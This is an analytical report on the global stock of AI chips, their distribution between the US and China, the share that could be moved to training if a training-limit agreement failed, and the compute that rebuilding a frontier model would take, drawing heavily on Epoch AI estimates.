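A four-month delay gives about 15 million H100e working at the end of 2025 and 33 to 37 million at the end of 2026. The calculations that follow use a central estimate of 35 million for the end of 2026, with a range of 23 to 53 million (a factor of 1.5 either way).

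The delay could grow if power becomes scarce. Chipmakers can increase production faster than some owners can build data centres or get grid connections, so chips would wait longer in storage. In a rebuild, a party could use these stored chips only as fast as it found power for them.

Dean's forecast from April 2025 roughly matches the current trend, even though it was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid AI progress. It estimated future supply from the capacity of factories that package chips and make their memory. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million by December 2027. The first figure was slightly below Epoch AI's 20 million, and the second will probably be low as well. At the current growth rate, total sales would pass 100 million H100e in the autumn of 2027, and the number in operation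 would pass it in early 2028.

With growth this fast, a reconstitution time calculated for the end of 2026 would soon be out of date unless an agreement also limited new chips.

### Which countries have the chips

For an agreement between governments, the location of the chips matters as well as their number. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records and domestic production figures, so they include chips that China makes itself.

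An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), used a different kind of evidence. It added up the performance of known AI computing clusters and found about 75 percent of the total in the United States and 15 percent in China. The US shares in the two estimates agree closely. The difference for China may be due to the study's earlier date or to which clusters the researchers could find.

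If the working stock has the same distribution, the United States would have about 25 million of the 35 million H100e at the end of 2026, China about 3.5 million and the rest of the world about 6 million. These figures are for chips located in each country, some of which may belong to foreign companies. Five American hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad.

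The figure for China is the least certain. Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The 2025 figure is less than 6 percent of 20 million, whereas a 10 percent share would be 2 million.

The two estimates measure different things, which explains at least part of the gap. The 1.16 million figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies use abroad. Epoch AI's separate estimate of chips physically smuggled into China is somewhat higher than those of other research groups. Customs records may also miss many smuggled chips, so smuggling may not explain the whole difference. The dates differ too, since the 10 percent share covers sales from 2022 into 2026, while the 1.16 million is a count for the end of 2025.

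There is some other evidence for each figure. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 come to about 710,000 H100e, which would be three-fifths of the 1.16 million if Chinese companies bought them all. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. But Bernstein estimated that China had about 14 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. Shares of 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States match that ratio, while 1.16 million H100e would be about 8 percent of the US total.

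We can update the lower estimate to the end of 2026. People familiar with Huawei's plans told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company expected to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At 0.76 H100e each, they would add 1.1 million H100e. Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips would add at least another 0.1 million, bringing the total to about 2.4 million. Some of these would not be running by the end of the year, which leaves about 2 million. A range of 2 to 3.5 million H100e working in China covers both estimates, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

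China's disadvantage is unlikely to disappear soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. But Chinese chips can be used for training. The Chinese company Meituan has released a model that it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips and considers comparable to Google's flagship.

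### The Horinger site

Estimates of national totals are easier to trust if researchers can locate the chips in specific data centres. Cottier and Bye tried to do this in November 2026 for Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so buildings with little cooling are unlikely to contain many of them. On this basis, they ruled out one of the three zones on the campus. The other two had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the colours of the fans are blurred, which indicates that they were turning. From such signs, they concluded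 that three of the buildings were in operation.

They then estimated which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and how many would fit. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which seems plausible for one of its main sites.

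According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land for the campus in October 2023, and the first AI building opened 20 months later, in June 2025. The second followed in May 2026 and the third in August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December, bringing the site to 104,000 H100e, and another to open in early 2028, bringing it to 141,000.

The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one of them has 123,000 H100e and says the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If China has at least 2 million H100e in operation, they must be spread over more than a dozen sites, and probably many more. A Chinese developer would therefore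 have to link several sites to train on as many chips as Colossus 2 has.

The study also suggests what governments could verify without cooperation. Satellite images can reveal a large site and roughly when it started operating, but the upper end of the interval for Horinger is almost four times the lower end. Inspectors with access to the building could count the chips.

### Chips used from abroad

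Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. This capacity was equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If so, rented chips in 2026 added about 30 to 50 percent to the capacity of chips working in China itself.

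The forecast for 2027 dates from October, before the US government restricted the practice. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip exports.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule on remote access to AI chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that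 is about 760 H100e, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. The rule counts connected data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States if their owner later transfers them or changes how they are used. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there. The government is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the details. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

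The rule could sharply reduce the number of chips available to Chinese developers, though it does not change the world total. China also could not rely on rented chips for a rebuild, because the host country or the United States could cut off access as soon as an agreement failed. China's reconstitution time should therefore be calculated mainly from the 2 to 3.5 million H100e on its own territory, with rented capacity as a separate, more favourable case.

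## How much of the stock could be moved to training

A party that abandons a training limit could move only some of its working chips to training, because some run services that the country cannot do without and others are poorly suited to training. The reallocatable share is the fraction of its installed stock that a party could move from other work to training. A country with 25 million H100e and a reallocatable share of one quarter would have 6.25 million H100e for the rebuild.

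Nobody has measured this share directly. The best evidence comes from who controls the chips today and what they use them for.

### Owning, renting and using

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, get only part of them. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee and agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic.

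A developer may also not control some of the chips that run its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers on its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), this capacity may be up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Only Microsoft could move those chips to research.

The share of chips that could be moved to training therefore depends on who makes the decision. A developer acting alone can move only the chips it rents or receives from its parent company, while a government can order the owners to move theirs, and a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI calculated that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and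 Meta about a tenth.

These ownership figures are less certain than the totals. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not publish a figure for each. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that design them.

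### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total chips available to each of five leading American developers at the end of 2025. The figures cover chips for research, training and inference, including any that were idle at times.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
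| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range, drew values from those ranges many times and recorded the results. The median is the middle result, and the interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's stock of chips from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and divided the power by what each type of chip and its server consume. As a check, it also converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 into chips at typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e, only 6 percent less than the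 estimate from electricity use.

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is an internal OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to underestimate a competitor, so Epoch AI used a wide range. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computation per watt than the rest of its fleet. On average, Anthropic got about 865 H100e per megawatt, or 1.19 million in total. Two Amazon campuses built largely for Anthropic account for 500,000 to 700,000 of that total.

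The Google DeepMind estimate is much less certain because Google does not say how many chips the division gets. Epoch AI calculated it in these steps:

- Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which about 69 percent, or 3.42 million, were running.
- Google's finance chief said that around half of its AI computing served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of that half, mostly to answer requests from business customers.
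- It guessed that DeepMind used 57 percent of the other half, which also covers Google's advertising, search, maps and other products.
- Together these give DeepMind 46 percent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running. Epoch AI assigned roughly half of that to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and added about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented. The rest of the 1.72 million ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts also estimated a roughly even split in 2025, but Epoch AI's interval for the division's share runs from a third to four-fifths.

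SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus sites. A newer run of the model gives 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000.

### What the other chips do

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, that is 38 percent of the 16 million H100e working worldwide at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, 12 million were working, and the share is 51 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably had less than half.

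Much of the remaining capacity belongs to cloud companies, which rent it to smaller AI developers and other businesses. Some of those customers run open-weight models, while others generate images and video or work on biology and robotics. Recommender systems also use a large share, and Meta trains its own on thousands of GPUs at a time. Those chips could probably train language models too, but Meta would lose advertising income if it moved them.

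The five developers' share has probably grown since. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Part of this growth comes from chips moving between companies. SpaceX has rented Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, and a further 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026. These rentals show that large blocks of chips can change users without anyone building a new data centre.

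### Research and inference

AI developers use their own chips for inference as well as for research and training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. The research share was higher in 2024, when most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40 percent of Google's total capacity went to DeepMind's training and research. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half its capacity serves the cloud business, because that would leave only 10 percent for DeepMind's consumer products and Google's other services.

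Research chips are the best guide to the share that could be moved to training, because developers have already shown that they can train models on them. If all five developers split their fleets as OpenAI did, they were using about 3.1 million H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, or 19 percent of the 16 million then working.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their capacity during 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, while the other three developers' capacity grew at the same rate as the world's working stock. At the end of the year, the five would have about 19 million of the 35 million H100e in operation. Half of the five developers' capacity would then be 27 percent of the world's working stock.

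Under a training limit, the owners of these chips would move them to inference or rent them out, and by the time the agreement failed, all of the chips would have paying customers. The chips would still have the memory and connections that the developers bought for training.

### Which chips are unsuitable

Training takes much more memory than inference. To serve a model, a computer needs its weights and some working space. Training also requires storing the latest correction to each weight and a record of earlier ones, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 45 terabytes. An Nvidia GB200 rack, which connects 72 chips, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so holding the model during training would take at least four racks. The weights alone, at one byte each, would fill about a fifth of one rack.

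Training uses thousands of racks, and the links between chips matter because every chip works on part of the same model and has to exchange results with the others at each step. Racks that answer requests can work independently, so a data centre designed only for inference might have fast links inside each rack and slow ones between them. It could still help with a rebuild by running small experiments or generating training data, including the many attempts at problems that a model makes when it learns by trial and error.

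Age is a smaller problem, mainly because the stock has grown so fast. Chips sold before 2025 make up at most about a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2026. Many of these older chips are H100s, which developers used for some of the largest training runs of their time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 of them in 2024.

Software incompatibility also divides the stock. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. A developer with training code for Nvidia chips could not run it unchanged on Google's TPUs. Anthropic already uses all three companies' chips, so it would have more choice. Other developers would have to adapt their code or leave part of the stock for inference.

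The share of chips that could be moved to training may fall in future as chip designs become more specialised. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes a trend towards specialised inference chips such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need very different balances of calculation and memory. If a limit on training lasted for years, companies would have little reason to pay for training features they could not use, so the share might fall even as the number of chips rose.

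### Serving capacity and training capacity

Counting chips in H100e works better for training than for inference, because H100e measures only how fast a chip can calculate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why inference also depends on memory. A model first processes the whole request at once, and its speed at this stage is limited by how fast the chip calculates. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the computer has to read the weights from memory again for each token.

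Epoch AI calculated this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights, on a GB200 rack. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack can use each reading for many users, so it is more efficient when it serves more of them at once. For requests of 8,000 tokens, memory speed is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous users, and calculation speed is the limit after that. For requests of 25,000 tokens, calculation speed becomes the limit at about 130 users.

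The number of tokens the chips can produce therefore depends heavily on the length of the requests. After adjusting its model to fit real tests, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, when each has 128,000. The chips' rated speed for training is the same in both cases.

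In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to measure serving capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP per second. Using the index and sales data, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The stock could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of peak 8-bit speed as a year earlier.

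Companies would lose less capacity to run AI agents by moving older chips to training than by moving newer ones. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200s, although their peak 8-bit speed per megawatt is only about 1.7 times as high. Suppose H200s and GB300s each provide half of a company's computing power, measured in H100e. Moving all the H200s to training would use half of the company's peak speed but only about 8 percent of its capacity to run agents. The 20-fold figure is a best case from the company that sells the chips. If the real advantage were fivefold, the loss would be about 25 percent.

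A party could therefore train on its older chips and keep its newest for customers, if the older chips had fast enough links. A government that wanted only the quickest rebuild would, at some sites, train on the newest chips and leave the older ones for customers, since the newest data centres are also the largest.

### One campus may be enough

A party could start a large training run without connecting chips across the country. Epoch AI found from satellite images, permits and company statements that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Its estimates for the largest American sites in late 2026 include some projections.

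| Site | Main users | Computing power (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic | 1.1 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.0 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.0 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Not identified | 1.0 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.7 |

For record-size sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time, and the opening date to be within three months of the one it predicts.

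At 50 percent utilisation, 1.1 million H100e perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. They would pass the 2025 draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 minutes. At 25 percent utilisation, this would still take only about half an hour.

The history of these sites suggests that a single one of them is large enough to train a frontier model. The world's largest site had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and about 760,000 at the end of May 2026. Developers can train one model across several campuses, but Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and says nobody had shown it at frontier scale. Most of the leading models released by autumn 2026 therefore probably came from training runs on fewer than 800,000 H100e. Five sites now have more than that, although New Carlisle exceeds it only slightly.

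A site's total capacity is an upper limit on what one training run there could use. Several companies may share a campus, as at Colossus 2, and a developer may divide its share among many jobs. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, but its largest disclosed training run in 2025 used 32,000. In a rebuild, the company or government in charge would first have to clear the other work from the site.

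A developer could run the main training job on one campus and use chips at other sites to test methods, generate data and serve customers, since this other work does not need fast connections between sites. So the share of chips a party can move may be much larger than the share it can use in a single run.

China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI lists about 130,000 H100e at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, so matching Colossus 2 would take eight or nine sites of that size. A developer could instead train for longer on fewer chips.

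### Would customers keep the chips busy?

Companies have strong commercial reasons not to take chips away from their customers, and those reasons became stronger in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. The company agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for computing, about as much as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

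Under its contract with SpaceX, Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, up from the roughly $1.30 to $1.60 that large buyers on long contracts paid in 2025. The price may include other services, but it suggests that Google found it very hard to get chips elsewhere.

The shortage may get worse. Google's token traffic and the world's have each grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve them grows 3.4-fold a year. Its rough estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The world's chips could still meet that demand when requests are short, but not if most of the work were long agent tasks. A company that stopped serving customers would lose income immediately, and the customers might not come back.

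Developers kept training in 2025 despite demand from customers. OpenAI had about a billion users to serve but kept about half its computing for research and development, because it expected better models to bring in more money later. If an agreement failed, each company would have the same reason to give up income now, and would also expect its competitors to resume training. A developer could move some customers to smaller models and serve them with fewer chips.

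A government that believed it was in a race could go further and order companies to give training priority, as governments have done with factories in wartime. The cost would be high but affordable. At $1.50 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, three months' use of all of Colossus 2 would cost about $4 billion to $11 billion, and three months' use of a quarter of the American stock, or 6.25 million H100e, about $21 billion to $62 billion. Companies worldwide were already investing in AI at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year, or about $250 billion every three months. A government may also decide not to pay the market price.

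Demand is therefore a good reason to expect companies to divert little of the stock to training if they act alone and the rivalry is mild. It is a much weaker constraint when a state thinks the other side will soon have a more capable model. Damage to hospitals, banks and public services that rely on AI would probably limit the diversion more than lost revenue would.

### Low, middle and high shares

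The calculations in later sections use three shares: 5, 25 and 60 percent. These are assumptions, and no survey or experiment supports them directly.

If a party moves 5 percent of its stock to training, it moves roughly its largest campus and leaves everything else alone. For the United States this is 1.25 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 holds. For China it is 100,000 to 175,000, close to the size of its largest sites. One company could do this without a government order, and most customers would hardly notice. A much lower figure is hard to justify for a party that has openly decided to rebuild.

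The 25 percent share would return to training about as much of the stock as developers used for research before the agreement (19 percent at the end of 2025 and 27 percent at the end of 2026, by the estimates above). The six American sites in the table together hold a similar share, about 23 percent of the country's working stock. Moving 25 percent to training would make services slower or more expensive for many customers, but developers accepted a similar division of their chips when they were free to train. The 25 percent share is the most reasonable single estimate for the United States. The evidence for China is weaker because Epoch AI's figures on use cover only American companies.

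The high case of 60 percent assumes a national emergency in which the government directs how the largest owners use their chips. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the high case assumes that about a sixth of their chips are needed for essential services or are unsuitable for training. That leaves 59 percent, rounded to 60. The hyperscalers' share is probably higher in the United States than worldwide, which leaves some room for error. A party could hardly move much more to training without shutting down services its own economy and government use.

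| Share moved | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | World (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.25 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 1.75 |
| 25 percent | 6.25 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 8.75 |
| 60 percent | 15 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 21 |

The high share is 12 times the low share, while estimates of the world's working stock range from 23 to 53 million H100e, a factor of only 2.3. Learning more about what each data centre does and which chips have fast connections to one another would therefore improve the estimate more than counting the chips more accurately.

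## How much computation a frontier model needs

A party that has moved chips to training still needs a fixed amount of computation to build a model. In the standard case, it has to run some preparatory experiments and then repeat the final training run, which produces the model. Developers rarely publish how much computation either takes, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

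One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

Training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

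Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give a figure 18 times too high. The formula covers only the first phase of training, on text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results.

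The other method starts from the hardware:

Training computation = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, with utilisation between 38 and 43 percent during the main phase. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format Meta used. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent more than the first method gives. Faults and restarts may explain the difference, since the hours chips spend interrupted add no training progress. The two results would agree if average utilisation were 35 percent.

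The number format affects the calculation because an H100-equivalent (H100e) is defined by 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is twice its 16-bit speed. A 16-bit run at 40 percent utilisation therefore achieves 20 percent of the speed that the H100e count implies.

Outsiders don't know the number of parameters or the chip-hours for most closed models, so Epoch AI estimates their training computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating computation to score, using models whose computation it knows, and reads off the computation that matches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for one DeepSeek model was 4.6 times too high. Reasoning models spend extra computation working through a problem before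 they answer, so their scores may follow a different curve, and Epoch AI does not use the method for them.

### The 2025 models

The largest training runs of 2025 with good estimates came from xAI, now SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and gives that estimate its highest confidence grade. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The cost of Grok 4 provides a rough check. Epoch AI put it at around $500 million in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At $1.50 per H100-hour, a typical price for large buyers that year, $500 million buys 333 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they provide 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

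The same check casts doubt on the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low confidence. A later Epoch AI article uses a cost of about $200 million for the first phase of training, which would pay for about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower figure is probably out of date.

GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks, such as coding, but it very likely took less computation to train. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for the first phase of training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could cut the first phase tenfold and still get the same performance. For example, it could spend $20 million on the first phase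 instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result would probably have been even better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training on that scale needs many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and both take longer to prepare for a bigger model. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

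Results that Anthropic published in December 2026 support this explanation. They include scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored only 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. The gains must have come from something other than better text prediction, most likely post-training.

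Epoch AI expected the reduction in computation to be temporary. Once post-training computation had grown to match the first phase, further gains would again require more computation overall, so GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5. This appears to have been right, since The New York Times reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, several times any plausible figure for GPT-4.5.

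### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's largest models seemed to be on the same scale, with some outside guesses near 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

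Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, repeated the statement the same day. It covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, and many of them took considerably less than 10^26. The figure applies to each training run separately. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish also confirmed that it includes post-training. The statement does not cover models released before 2026 or the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, two of which scored higher than any released Claude model. Because the statement covers only "most" of the models released this year, some of those may also be exceptions.

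The exceptions could be the models a party would want to rebuild. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If so, the models below 10^26 are mostly earlier and smaller Opus versions. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for Fable 5. The statement does not rule out 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest model, but it makes that figure less likely, since Nesov had also overestimated the Opus models. The previous guess of 3 × 10^26 for Opus 4 versions was at least three times too high for any version the statement covers.

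Comparisons between these figures are also uncertain because nobody has said whether Anthropic counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Nesov's earlier guess for Opus was in 8-bit operations, and the one for Fable 5 was in 16-bit operations. A chip can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so 10^26 FLOP could take quite different numbers of chip-hours depending on which are counted.

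When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's training computation figure may leave out the computation used to train the large one. Epoch AI raises this as an open question about how to define training computation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos in this way. If so, a party could not rebuild Opus 4.8 with less than 10^26 FLOP unless it still had Mythos or the data Mythos had produced. In the standard case, a party that has destroyed its weights keeps its data, but it would have to train the larger model first if an agreement also required it to destroy saved outputs.

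| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.6 to 2 × 10^26 | Test scores and cost |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with similar models; speculative |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's highest confidence grade |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate that agrees with the cost |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Less than 1 × 10^26 | Anthropic's own statement |
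| Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10^26 | Illustrative figure from an online comment |
| Largest Claude model (2026) | Up to 13 × 10^26 | Outside guesses |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10 × 10^26 | Press report |

A reasonable range for the final run in the standard case is 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, with a middle value of 3 × 10^26. The low end assumes that a party can match the strongest released models with about as much compute as Anthropic uses for its other models. The high end is roughly the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The middle value is near the geometric mean of the two, which suits an estimate that could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction. This value is an assumption and would change if a developer published the compute used for one of its largest models.

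### Experiments before the final run

The final training run ends a much longer process. According to Epoch AI, a company first runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data, tests which ideas work, and trains whole models that it never releases. Epoch AI found from media reports that experiments alone took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024.

Spending gives a rough idea of the ratio of total development computation to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including final runs, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. The final run for GPT-4.5 probably cost between $200 million and $500 million. The 2024 total is 10 to 25 times that, but some of it paid for other models, so the ratio for GPT-4.5 alone would be lower.

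*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. More than half of that, or at least $4.45 billion, went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which costs about $310 million even at the high price of $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Anthropic's research budget for those six months could therefore have paid for at least 14 such runs. Its spending has kept growing, and Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that computing and infrastructure cost the company nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

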